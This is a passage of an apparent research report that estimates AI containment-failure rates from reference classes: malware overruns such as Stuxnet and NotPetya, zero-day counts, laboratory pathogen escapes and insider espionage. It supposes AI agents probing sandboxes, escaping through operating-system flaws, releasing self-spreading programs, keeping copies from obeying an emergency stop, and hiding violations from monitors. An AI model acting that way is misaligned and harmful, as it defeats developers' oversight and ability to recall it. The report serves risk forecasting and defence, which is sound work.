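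A forecaster who had seen only nine cases like the smaller Stuxnet infections would have expected a tenth to cause about 400 further infections, and would have been wrong by a factor of twenty. Forecasts for anything that copies itself should therefore give a range of outcomes and state the probability of a very large one.

### Selection on failure

A base rate for this class would be the number of self-spreading malware operations that exceeded their intended limits, divided by the number that had such limits. Large overruns are hard to hide, so the number of failures is fairly well known. But governments seldom disclose operations that went to plan, so the number of successes is not well known.

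Malware cases enter the record because they went wrong, which statisticians call selection on the outcome. Symantec later discovered an older version of Stuxnet, Stuxnet 0.5, which was in circulation by November 2007 and spread less aggressively. Nobody identified it until after the later versions had become famous. If those versions had spread no more aggressively, the whole operation might still be secret and therefore missing from every count.

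Two public datasets might supply the missing denominator. The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, including attacks by criminals and other private groups. The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset covers only incidents between rival states. In an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, its creators report 433 such incidents from 2000 to 2020, of which 61% were espionage, 28% simple disruption and 10.7% more serious degradation of the target's systems.

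Neither source gives a count of self-spreading operations. The EuRepoC (2023) codebook comes closest, with a category for malware that arrives on removable media, but this category describes how attackers got in, not whether the malware kept spreading. How far the attackers meant it to spread is even harder to record. Valeriano and Maness (2018), who both worked on the dyadic dataset, concede in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* that researchers can observe only what happened, not what the attackers intended.

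The datasets can still provide rough bounds on the share of self-spreading programs that spread beyond their intended targets. Suppose that Stuxnet and NotPetya were the only ones that did so among the 433 incidents. If all 433 incidents involved self-spreading programs, the share would be 0.5%. If only the 46 or so degradation incidents did, it would be 4%. If the only self-spreading programs were Stuxnet 0.5, the later Stuxnet and NotPetya, and Stuxnet 0.5 stayed within its limits, the share would be two out of three.

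Even 0.5% is not a true minimum, because secret operations are missing from the 433. A forecaster can correct for them with an assumption about publicity. Let k be the number of times likelier an overrun is to become public than an operation that stayed within bounds. Then

true odds of an overrun = odds in the public record / k

The table applies this to the three known programs, with and without NotPetya.

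| k | True share of overruns, with NotPetya | Without NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 17% | 9% |
| 100 | 2% | 1% |

Nobody knows k, but the history of Stuxnet 0.5 suggests that it is well above 1, and for secret military programs it could easily exceed 100. The share of overruns therefore lies between about 1% and 67%, and even these bounds are uncertain. The calculation uses at most three data points, two of which are versions of the same weapon, and relies on guesses about what the makers wanted. It also omits overruns that nobody noticed, and including them would raise the share.

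The number of overruns per year is less uncertain. The dyadic dataset has two in 21 years, or about one a decade, with a 95% confidence interval from one every 3 years to one every 87. But this rate depends on how many operations states carry out, and the sources also disagree about that. The dyadic dataset averages about 21 incidents a year. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (Herpig, 2025) reports 268 state-linked incidents from EuRepoC's data between January 2020 and June 2025, or about 49 a year, even excluding the Russia–Ukraine war. Different periods and definitions explain part of the gap.

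Valeriano and Maness object to drawing conclusions from a few famous cases. They argue that the study of cyber conflict has concentrated on prominent attacks such as Stuxnet, although the typical operation is limited and restrained. The dyadic dataset, which rates severity from 1 to 10, supports them, with few incidents at 5 or 6 and none above. Estimates of financial losses also support them. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts losses from such catastrophes at $40 billion over 26 years, about $1.5 billion a year, while Larsson cites annual losses of over $150 billion from cyber incidents of all kinds.

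This is a good reason not to treat NotPetya as the normal result of a cyber operation, but a weaker reason to expect AI crossings to be mild. The Irregular Warfare Initiative also notes that states have held back for fear of a runaway weapon, so the record is modest partly because some risky operations were never launched. AI developers, by contrast, run their agents hundreds of thousands of times, and few of those runs get the scrutiny that a military gives to a cyberweapon.

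Larsson reviewed 74 papers on collateral damage from cyber operations and suggests using the new open datasets to find out which capabilities cause the most damage. Herpig proposes "lacking or losing operational control" as one of seven signs of an irresponsible operation. If the datasets included that sign and whether the malware could spread unaided, forecasters would at least have a denominator for the published cases. AI developers can get a denominator more easily, because they can log every run, including the many in which nothing happens.

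### How often isolation software proves flawed

Worms show what happens once a program is outside its creators' control. Whether an AI agent gets that far depends partly on how often the software meant to isolate it has a usable flaw. Google's security researchers publish a yearly count of zero-days, which they define as vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a fix was publicly available. The latest edition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90.

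| Year | All zero-days | In operating systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 33 |
| 2024 | 78 | 31 |
| 2025 | 90 | 39 |

Operating systems matter here because many sandboxes rely on them to keep programs apart. Web browsers are a closer comparison, since they run code from unknown websites inside a sandbox. Charrier and colleagues describe four flaws that attackers used in 2025 to escape browser sandboxes. All four involved the operating system or hardware underneath, and none was a general fault in the sandbox itself. An AI could likewise escape from a developer's faultless sandbox because of a component that someone else made.

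If such flaws were discovered at random at a rate of four a year, at least one would appear in about 28% of months. This is not the chance of an escape per run, because nobody counted how often the browsers ran. In the formula c = a × s + m, the number of flaws is relevant to s, the share of escape attempts that succeed. Against a well-maintained sandbox, s will be close to zero for an agent that can't find or exploit new flaws, but for an agent that can, it may be close to 1 until somebody fixes the flaw.

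The counts are also biased in both directions. Charrier and colleagues include only flaws that someone detected and disclosed. Browser zero-days fell to a record low in 2025, which they attribute partly to better defences, but they also think that attackers have become better at hiding. Attackers often need to combine several flaws to reach one goal, so the number of flaws overstates the number of complete routes out. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, which is consistent with attackers and defenders improving at about the same pace. Google's researchers expect AI to speed up both sides, so that balance may not last.

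### How well malware fits AI

Malware belongs among the reference classes mainly because it copies itself, but a worm does this far more easily than a large model could. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, it would take about 22 hours to reach another computer, while a ten-kilobyte worm would take less than a millisecond. The model would then need specialised chips to run at a useful speed, and most computers don't have them. Forecasts based on past worms would therefore overstate how fast a model could spread. Past worms are a better guide to what might happen if an agent released its own small self-spreading program, which would let it affect outside computers without moving its weights.

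Malware has no judgement, so it tries only the routes its makers programmed, and every copy tries them whenever it can. An AI agent may choose not to try to escape, or it may look for a route that nobody foresaw. Worms therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent will try to escape, and they probably understate how resourceful a persistent agent would be.

The barriers differ even more, because the limits on the Xerox worm and on Stuxnet's sabotage were mostly code inside the programs themselves rather than walls their makers had built around them. The nearest AI equivalent is an agent that has learned or been told to stay within its task, not an agent in a sandbox. Such limits can fail in ways their designers did not expect. At Xerox, a rule for replacing lost segments made the worm spread endlessly once a copy was corrupted. Forecasters who want cases of self-copying things held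 behind physical walls have to turn to pathogens in laboratories.

How soon people noticed a program depended on how much trouble it caused. They noticed NotPetya and the Morris worm within hours and Xerox's worm the next morning, but Stuxnet, which caused much less obvious disruption, went unreported for at least a year. If AI follows the same pattern, developers will learn promptly of crossings that break something and will miss many of the harmless ones. Anyone relying on a record of known crossings would then overestimate the harm of a typical crossing and underestimate how often crossings happen.

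The Xerox case is most instructive about recapture. Shoch and Hupp stopped every copy with one message because they had prepared the command in advance and owned the network. After the Morris worm and Stuxnet, outsiders had to clean or repair machines one by one. Symantec expected Stuxnet's infection rate to fall as owners updated their computers, but noted that worms of this kind usually keep spreading among machines that nobody updates. Escaped models might be easier to find, since fewer places have the hardware to run them. But an emergency stop works only on copies that still receive and obey it, and a capable agent might have reasons to prevent its copies from doing so.

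## Pathogen escapes and infections in laboratories

Pathogens copy themselves, as computer worms do, but laboratory staff keep them behind physical barriers and follow strict rules for handling them. Laboratories work at four biosafety levels, from basic precautions at level 1 to maximum containment at level 4. Most of the evidence below concerns level 3 (BSL-3), where staff typically handle dangerous agents in cabinets that draw air away from the worker.

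### Exposure, infection and spread

Discussions of laboratory accidents often fail to distinguish three events. An exposure is contact with a pathogen inside the laboratory, such as through a needle prick or a spill. In an infection, the pathogen has begun to multiply in a worker, with or without symptoms. In community spread, it has reached people or animals outside. On the four-level scale, an exposure is close to an attempt, because the outer barriers still hold. An infected worker who goes home is a crossing, illness in the community is harm to outsiders, and an epidemic that nobody can stop corresponds to lasting operation beyond the developer's control.

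Official terms can hide these differences. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with anthrax, Ebola and other listed agents, defines a release as any incident that exposes a worker to an agent or lets an agent past the innermost barriers. It received 273 reports of releases in 2024, but none of the releases made anyone ill or spread outside a laboratory.

Illness is also a narrower term than infection. According to SEJ's *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents*, the programme said that no laboratory worker became sick in 2015. But *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists three American infections from that year that were detected only by antibodies in the workers' blood. These cases come from the programme's own reports to Congress.

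### The main records

The United States and Canada both require laboratories to report certain incidents. The US figures for 2004 to 2010 come from *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). The Canadian figures come from *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) and the annual report *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*.

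| Record | Releases or exposures | Known infections | Spread to community |
|---|---|---|---|
| US select agents, 2004–2010 | 639 | 11 | none |
| US select agents, 2015 | 199 | 3, without illness | not given |
| US select agents, 2024 | 273 | no illness | none |
| Canada, 2016–2022 | 361 | not given | not given |
| Canada, 2023 | about 67 | 3, and 1 suspected | not given |

About 1.7% of the American reports from 2004 to 2010 involved an infection, and Manheim and Lewis put the share in later years at about 1%. The Canadian share for 2023 was between 4% and 5%. The Canadian figure includes only confirmed exposures, whereas many American reports describe possible ones. Canada's system also covers common bacteria, and two of its three confirmed infections were with *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

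The 2024 American figures provide little information about the infection rate, because 230 registered institutions are too few. If each had a 0.2% chance of an infection per year, there would still be no infections at any of them in about two years out of three.

Manheim and Lewis collected 71 events from 1975 to 2016, using earlier lists, news stories, books and documents released under freedom of information laws. Their search was not systematic, and the list mixes infections with missing samples, exposures that infected nobody and deliberate attacks. The list is useful for studying how things go wrong, but it can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many laboratory-years it covers.

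In *The Lancet Microbe*, Blacksell and colleagues (2024) reviewed reports of laboratory infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, they found 309 cases, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens, and attributed 69.3% of the cases to procedural errors by staff. Their percentages for escapes by risk group are consistent with a total of about 16 escapes. However, Kimman and colleagues, whom Manheim and Lewis quote, found no apparent direct cause for most laboratory infections. Investigators may record an error when they can find one and leave cases where they can't out of the tally.

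The 309 cases come to about 14 a year worldwide, which is certainly far too low. An anonymous survey in Belgium, also described by Manheim and Lewis, found between 74 and 95 previously unreported infections over about five years, or 15 to 19 a year in one small country. Public reports had mentioned three. The survey covered hospital laboratories as well as research laboratories, but many of the published cases also came from hospital laboratories.

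### Two escapes

In 2004, researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS at work. Manheim and Lewis report two infected researchers and either six or eleven further cases in the community, depending on the source. The first case identified was one researcher's mother, who died. The laboratory's monitoring therefore failed to detect the infections before the virus spread outside.

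*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* counts six separate escapes of SARS, four from the Beijing laboratory, one from a laboratory in Singapore and one from Taipei. The Singapore case was a student working with West Nile virus who did not know that the samples also contained SARS. Officials traced 84 contacts and quarantined 25 of them, and nobody else fell ill. At least one escape spread to the community, but six escapes of one virus are a small sample.

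Foot-and-mouth disease escaped from the Pirbright site in England in 2007. Manheim and Lewis explain that two laboratories there shared a drainage system, and that partly disinfected waste from one of them flowed through old pipes to a final treatment stage. Nobody had properly inspected or maintained the pipes, and an independent review concluded that they had very likely leaked. The outbreak led to the slaughter of herds at four locations and restricted British meat exports for several months.

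The Pirbright escape did not require a worker to be infected, so a forecast that multiplies the chance of an infected worker by the chance of onward spread would leave it out.

### The dispute over ferret experiments

In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Some of these experiments had produced bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets through the air. Scientists disagreed about how likely such a virus was to escape, largely because they chose different reference classes.

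Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from the US select agent reports for 2004 to 2010. BSL-3 laboratories had reported four infections. The programme had an average of 292 registered laboratories over seven years, or 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was

4 / 2,044 ≈ 0.2% per laboratory-year

They then multiplied this by the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrollable outbreak. A simulation by Merler and colleagues had put that chance at about 10 to 20%, and simpler models ranged from 5 to 60%. The wider range gave an estimated 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year.

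The 0.2% rate is based on only four infections, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.5%. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the rate a minimum because the denominator also includes BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, as the programme had not published separate figures. This error is probably small, since 77% of registered institutions had approval for BSL-3 work in 2024. If the share was similar earlier, the corrected rate would be about 0.25%.

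The unit of exposure matters much more. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used records from the BSL-3 laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. The rate implied by the select agent reports, four infections in 70,000 person-years, is about 165 times lower. Many people approved to handle select agents rarely do so, but this would explain the whole gap only if approved people averaged just 12 hours a year in the laboratory. Older safety practices, missed infections and chance probably account for some of the gap.

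### A narrower class

Ron Fouchier, who ran some of the ferret experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, replied that the average American laboratory was the wrong comparison. His staff worked through gloves fitted to airtight boxes, worked in pairs when handling animals, and were vaccinated against the virus they studied. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier noted that none of the American infections involved a virus, so he took the risk for work with viruses to be below 1 in 70,000 per person per year. He then reduced that figure by a factor for each protection.

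| Step | Factor | Chance of infection per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | – | below 1 in 70,000 |
| Airtight boxes, training, work in pairs | 0.1 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination | 0.35 | 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 0.2 | 1 in 10 million |

With ten people in the laboratory, this comes to less than one infection per million years. Fouchier then divided the 5 to 60% chance of onward spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would cut the worker's contacts from about a hundred to one or none, and by 2 because a virus adapted to ferrets would spread less well among people. The result was less than one infection with onward spread per 33 billion years.

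This estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but little of the difference comes from data on a narrower reference class. Counting only viruses, and only ten people instead of the 34 or so with access at an average institution, lowers the infection rate by a factor of about 14. The multipliers account for the remaining factor of almost 3 million. Fouchier took the figures for vaccines and antiviral drugs from clinical studies, but he acknowledged that the tenfold benefit of the other laboratory precautions was an assumption.

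### The reply

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. They pointed out that he had removed bacterial infections from the numerator but kept the bacterial laboratories in the denominator. They also knew of no evidence that BSL-3 laboratories have fewer accidents when they work with viruses. Manheim and Lewis cite an older review that counted 418 viral infections in research laboratories and 84 bacterial ones. These counts provide no such evidence either, but without denominators they don't prove that virus research is more dangerous.

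Fouchier had also treated zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years as proof of a rate below 1 in 2,044. The standard upper limit is three times as high. If the true rate is p, the chance of no infections in n laboratory-years is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3. The 95% upper limit is therefore

p = 3 / n

With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the 95% upper limit on the infection rate is 0.15% per laboratory-year, barely below the 0.2% that Fouchier was disputing. If only half of those years involved viruses, the limit would be 0.29%. The absence of viral infections was therefore compatible with viral laboratories being no safer than the rest.

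Lipsitch and Inglesby called the tenfold safety factor arbitrary and argued that Fouchier had counted some protections twice. Many workers in the American data had already received vaccines or prompt treatment, so the 0.2% was largely a rate of infection despite those measures.

The objection about location is more fundamental. In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control moved dangerous material out of a BSL-3 laboratory in three widely reported accidents. In two of them, staff believed the material was harmless, and in the third they did not know that a sample also contained a dangerous flu virus. Airtight boxes and vaccinated staff in the original laboratory do not protect people elsewhere who receive a mislabelled sample.

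Quarantine works only if someone notices the exposure, so if 5% of infections go unnoticed, it can't reduce the average chance of spread by more than a factor of 20, even if it works perfectly in the other 95%. Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought that vaccines and drugs would make a detected case five to eight times less infectious, rather than a hundred times.

Finally, they cited an argument by Ord and colleagues that a very low calculated risk may be smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's reasoning fails and his laboratory is no safer than average. That possibility alone adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.2% a year, or one infection per 50,000 years, which is 20 times his estimate.

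Fouchier was right that laboratories differ and that his was probably safer than most. He also pointed out that a decade of similar transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. His evidence could support a rate modestly below the average, but not one as low as one infection in a million years. Fouchier disclosed his interest in restarting the research. Lipsitch and Inglesby, who had publicly supported the moratorium, recommended that people without a personal stake make the assessment.

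### How far to narrow a class

A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer observations. Researchers would need 15,000 laboratory-years without an infection to show, from that record alone, that a type of laboratory is ten times safer than the 0.2% average. Thirty laboratories would take 500 years to reach that total. Confirming Fouchier's figure in the same way would take 3 million infection-free laboratory-years.

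When there are too few recorded incidents to support a narrow reference class, forecasters have to rely on engineering judgement. The failure probability they assign to each protection may seem reasonable, but multiplying these probabilities soon gives a tiny number, which is right only if the protections fail independently. It is safer to start with the rate for a broad class and adjust it modestly for evidence about the particular laboratory. Forecasters can do this with formal methods for combining broad and narrow classes.

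AI developers can measure failure rates in narrow reference classes much more easily than biologists can. After 300,000 runs without a model crossing the sandbox boundary, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100,000 runs, provided that the runs were independent and monitoring would have caught every crossing. But the count should restart whenever a new model or a redesigned sandbox makes the old runs unrepresentative. Even a very large number of clean runs may be too few to estimate how often a model would escape and keep operating outside the developer's control.

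The right class also depends on who is asking. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, calculated the chance of at least one escape over ten years as

E = 1 − (1 − p)^(10n)

where p is the annual rate per laboratory and n is the number of laboratories doing the research.

| Annual rate per laboratory | One laboratory | Thirty laboratories |
|---|---|---|
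| 0.2%, from the US data | 2% | 45% |
| 0.02%, Klotz's guess for a very careful laboratory | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.0001%, Fouchier's estimate | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Klotz thought it very unlikely that all thirty laboratories would be as careful as Fouchier's. A safety officer in Rotterdam can reasonably focus on one laboratory, but a government deciding whether to allow the research needs the accident rate across every laboratory that will do it. Likewise, a regulator of AI developers needs the rate of containment failures across all developers.

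Klotz's figures also show how easily one of the three events can be counted as another. He treated the four American infections as escapes into the community, assuming that they had gone undetected or unreported and that the workers had taken them home. Lipsitch and Inglesby counted them only as infections of workers. None of the 11 infections in those reports spread to anyone else.

### Multiplying escape by spread

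Both sides of the dispute used the same basic formula:

chance of an outbreak = chance of an infection × chance that an infection spreads

Someone forecasting AI containment failures can likewise multiply the chance of a crossing by the chance that a crossing leads to lasting operation. Data on crossings, the milder event, are plentiful, so the forecaster needs to guess only about lasting operation, the severe one.

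The second term must be an average over all infections, including unnoticed ones. Suppose that staff notice 90% of infections, and that 1% of the noticed infections spread, compared with 50% of the unnoticed ones. The average chance of spread is then 5.9%. A forecaster who looked only at noticed cases would use 1% and underestimate the risk of an outbreak by a factor of about six. The lapse that lets a virus or an AI escape may also keep people from noticing the escape.

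Past cases are compatible with most of the 5 to 60% range for the chance of spread. None of the 11 American infections spread, which is compatible with a chance of up to about a quarter, and at least one of the six SARS escapes did spread. The right figure depends heavily on the pathogen.

### What mandatory reporting does to a rate

US laboratories filed about 91 release reports a year from 2004 to 2010, 199 in 2015 and 273 in 2024, while the number of registered institutions fell from an average of 292 to 230. Infections, which are harder to overlook than possible exposures, did not increase in step with the reports. There were 11 from 2004 to 2010, and Manheim and Lewis found that infections continued at one or two a year. They conclude that reporting improved and that the true number of accidents probably stayed level or fell.

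Reporting rules also determine which laboratories are counted. Of the 273 reports in 2024, 190 came from unregistered laboratories, mostly ones that handle patients' samples and may find a select agent unexpectedly. Dividing all 273 reports by the 230 registered institutions gives 1.2 releases per institution per year, while using only the 83 reports from registered institutions gives 0.36. Unregistered laboratories also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, so most of the people at risk worked in places that had not prepared for that particular hazard.

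Official statistics may leave out laboratory infections that fall outside the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that, beyond the select agent rules, the US has no overarching law with enforceable penalties for laboratory safety. The Select Agent Program reports no deaths among laboratory workers from regulated work since it began in 2003. But a researcher at the University of Chicago died of plague in 2009, and according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, 92 other people received preventive antibiotics. The programme's count could exclude this death because the programme can exempt weakened strains from its rules.

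Where reporting is voluntary, the number of known accidents depends on who searches for them. About two-fifths of the events that Manheim and Lewis list date from 2003 to 2006, the years for which a campaign group called the Sunshine Project requested records from American universities. Research on dangerous pathogens also expanded after 2001, so the requests don't explain the whole cluster. Manheim and Lewis add that workers expect blame for accidents and laboratories fear losing money, which discourages both from reporting.

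Some escapes go unreported. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* compared the genomes of bacteria from around the world and inferred that a common laboratory strain had escaped several times. Close relatives of the strain had turned up in rivers and on fruit, vegetables and nuts, and they continue to infect people and animals.

If governments start requiring AI developers to report containment failures, the recorded rate will probably jump even if nothing else changes. Forecasters should then compare severe incidents before and after the rule, since developers are less likely to have missed or concealed those. Forecasters should also record which developers and kinds of event the rule covers.

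### How well laboratories fit AI

Laboratories resemble AI developers most closely in their staff and procedures. Trained people work with something they know to be dangerous, follow written rules that are stricter for greater hazards, and still make mistakes. The accidents of 2014 happened at one of the most respected institutions in the field. In those cases, staff were wrong about a single fact concerning a sample, and that was enough for it to pass several barriers. Several safeguards could fail in a similar way if an AI developer wrongly believed that a test environment had no internet connection.

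A large difference from AI containment is that a pathogen does not look for a way out. Viruses can evolve, but they can't study a barrier, remember past openings or change their behavior when they are observed. Laboratory accidents therefore inform only m, the crossings through open boundaries, in the formula c = a × s + m. A weakness in a laboratory's barriers can also have no consequences for years if no accident exposes it, whereas a capable agent that probes its sandbox may find a weakness in an afternoon. Laboratory accident rates are therefore likely to be too low for models that try to get out.

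The analogy with pathogens works better for copying and recapture. The formula for total copies, 1 / (1 − R), applies to infections as well as to malware, and public health officials try to push R below 1 by tracing and isolating contacts. This worked for SARS but not in 1977, when human activity reintroduced an influenza strain that had been out of circulation since the 1950s. The virus infected millions of people, and nobody knows whether it came from a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial or something else. Lipsitch and Inglesby observe that nobody has ever stopped an easily transmissible influenza from spreading worldwide once it was widespread. A copied model may be just as hard to recall, although it doesn't spread through physical proximity.

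Laboratory infections take longer to detect than prison escapes, because an infected worker may feel well for days and some never have symptoms. The Beijing outbreak was discovered through a patient outside the laboratory, and outsiders may also be the first to notice an AI crossing. Laboratories use the same pathogens and safety levels for decades, so their annual rate of 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory is probably more stable than the rate for AI and may remain reasonably accurate. For AI, the more useful figure is the share of exposures that become infections, roughly 1 to 5%, as a rough guide to how many lapses lead to something worse.

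All these accident rates leave out deliberate theft. Manheim and Lewis report that investigators traced the 2001 US anthrax letters, which infected 22 people and killed five, to a government researcher who had taken the bacteria from his own laboratory.

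## Insiders who take secrets out

Investigators blamed the anthrax letters on a researcher who worked in a laboratory. Insiders matter to AI containment in two ways. First, an AI agent with passwords, files and a task is analogous to an employee with the same access. Second, an insider can directly cause a containment failure by copying a model's weights to an outside computer, which ends the developer's control over that copy regardless of what the model itself would have done.

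Data on insiders can help forecast what AI agents will do only if software behaves like staff. Forecasting theft by staff doesn't require that assumption, because AI developers employ people. The only doubt is how closely those people resemble the ones in the data. A theft of weights can also lead directly to the highest level of severity, lasting operation beyond the developer's control, even if no agent ever probed a sandbox. A theft of designs or plans is not a containment failure, because no AI system has had an effect outside its limits, but it may help someone cause one later.

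### A rate for known espionage

The longest public record of insider theft concerns American spies. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) used open sources to study 209 people who committed espionage or related offences, including leaks and the theft of trade secrets. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 37 held a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information.

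A rate also requires the number of people with clearances, which nobody counted properly for most of that period. FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives an official estimate of 3.2 million for 1993 and a count of 4.9 million for 2012. An official estimate of 2.4 million for 2009 was far too low, since the first full count, a year later, found 4.3 million. FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* reports a peak of 5.1 million in 2013 and 4.2 million in 2015. If the average over the 26 years was 4 million, the rate of known espionage was

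37 / (26 × 4 million) ≈ 0.36 per million person-years

The 95% confidence interval is about 0.25 to 0.49. Changing the assumed average headcount to 3 or 5 million moves the estimate to 0.47 or 0.28, so the poor headcount data add about as much uncertainty as chance does. Even California's prison institutions, with 0.4 escapes per 10,000 prisoner-years, had a rate more than 100 times higher.

Many people who are eligible to see classified information don't have access to any. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees US intelligence, counts 4.2 million eligible people, of whom 2.9 million had access. If the proportion was similar in earlier years and all the spies had access, the rate among people with access was about 0.5 per million. The gap has since widened at the Department of War, where ClearanceJobs reports about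 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal 2026 and at most 2.4 million with access. As that gap grows, the rate per eligible person would fall even if nobody became more trustworthy. AI developers have the same problem if they count runs in which the agent had no access to anything valuable.

The level of access matters too. Of the 37 spies, 26 had Top Secret clearances. About a third of cleared people held one in 2019. If that share was typical, people with Top Secret clearances were about five times as likely as other cleared people to become known spies. They may have had more to sell, or their employers may have watched them more closely.

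The official statistics are unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 figures that seven agencies submitted on clearances, including headcounts and processing times, and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. That review covered 2024, so it does not show how wrong the older headcounts were.

### Spies whom nobody has caught

All these rates include only known spies. Herbig has no doubt that there are more cases that the authorities have not made public, and others that nobody has discovered. If d is the share of spies who become known, the true rate is the known rate divided by d.

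The table applies this to theft by staff. It assumes that ten AI developers each give 500 people enough access to steal model weights, and that these people are as likely to steal them as Americans with security clearances are to spy. Over ten years, that comes to 50,000 person-years.

| Share of spies who become known | True rate per million person-years | Chance of at least one theft in ten years |
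|---|---|---|
| All | 0.36 | 1.8% |
| Half | 0.7 | 3.5% |
| One in ten | 3.6 | 16% |
| One in a hundred | 36 | 83% |

The value of d matters far more than anything in the earlier calculation, and we can't get it from the espionage record. Some of the people Herbig added after 2008 had started spying decades earlier. Marta Velazquez became a Cuban agent in 1983, but her case did not become public until 2013. Such cases prove that d was once lower than it is now, but they don't show how many spies remain undetected.

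The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Several of the people Herbig describes tried to sell secrets to undercover FBI agents. A careful spy with an established buyer would be less likely to make that mistake, so the record probably overrepresents clumsy spies. Some of the people caught in stings might never have found a real buyer, so counting them raises the known rate.

AI developers can estimate d for their agents by planting test violations in the logs and counting how many their monitors catch, or by having experts examine a random sample of runs that raised no alarm. If the monitors catch 40 of 50 planted violations, d is about 0.8 for violations of that kind. It will be lower for an agent that hides its violations better than the testers hid theirs.

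### How long spies last and why they spy

Most known spies who passed information did so for at least a year. Herbig reports how long they spied, grouped by the period in which they began.

| Length of spying | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Under 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 to 5 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
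| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

These figures are only a rough guide to detection lag, because some people stopped spying long before anyone found out. Part of the decline in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening for counterespionage, may appear only because the data end in 2015. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then, and the data omit anyone who was still undetected.

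Spies can do great damage over long careers. Ana Montes, whom Velazquez had recruited, became the top intelligence official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Cuba for 17 years. Gwendolyn and Walter Kendall Myers spied for Cuba for three decades. Police recapture most escaped prisoners within a year, but 71% of the spies who passed information after 1990 continued for more than a year, and the information they passed could not be recovered.

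Money was the only or main motive for 37% of spies who began after 1990, down from 63% in the 1980s. Another 35% acted mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause, 15% out of resentment, usually over their treatment at work, and 10% to please someone. Herbig's coders inferred these motives from published accounts, and spies tend to describe their motives favorably once caught. About 59% volunteered, and foreign intelligence services, friends or relatives recruited the rest.

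### Severity and organisational failure

A rate per person counts each insider once, no matter how much they took. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), took a huge number of secret documents and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. Edward Buchanan, an Air Force trainee, offered secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union in 1985 before he had any. If 99 insiders took ten documents each and one took a million, the median theft would be ten documents and the average about 10,000, but neither number would describe both kinds of insider.

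Digital storage makes it easier to take a large amount of secret material at once. Electronic files made up 3% of the known forms in which the earliest group of spies passed information, and 28% for the latest group. A single theft of a complete set of model weights takes the whole model, though the file's size gives some protection because transferring a terabyte is easier to notice than transferring a few pages. An engineer who remembers how to train the model can pass on that knowledge without taking a file. Ten of the 62 spies without clearances relied on their own memories of classified information.

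Strong outer barriers do little against people who are already inside. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) report that insiders commit a large share of thefts even from heavily guarded sites. They found that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, and they think the same is true of the other cases, in which the material disappeared without anyone noticing. Because these findings cover only thefts that occurred, they are evidence about who steals but can't be used to estimate how often thefts occur.

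Bunn and Sagan observe that organisations often struggle to understand insider threats. Herbig's cases show some of the ways in which they fail:

- They rely on vetting. Walter Kendall Myers had been spying for years when he took the State Department job that gave him a clearance. James Fondren regained a Top Secret clearance in 2001 after four years of writing reports for a contact who worked for the Chinese government.
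- They rely on people to report themselves. Benjamin Bishop had to declare his foreign contacts, so he changed his Chinese lover's name to a man's name on the form.
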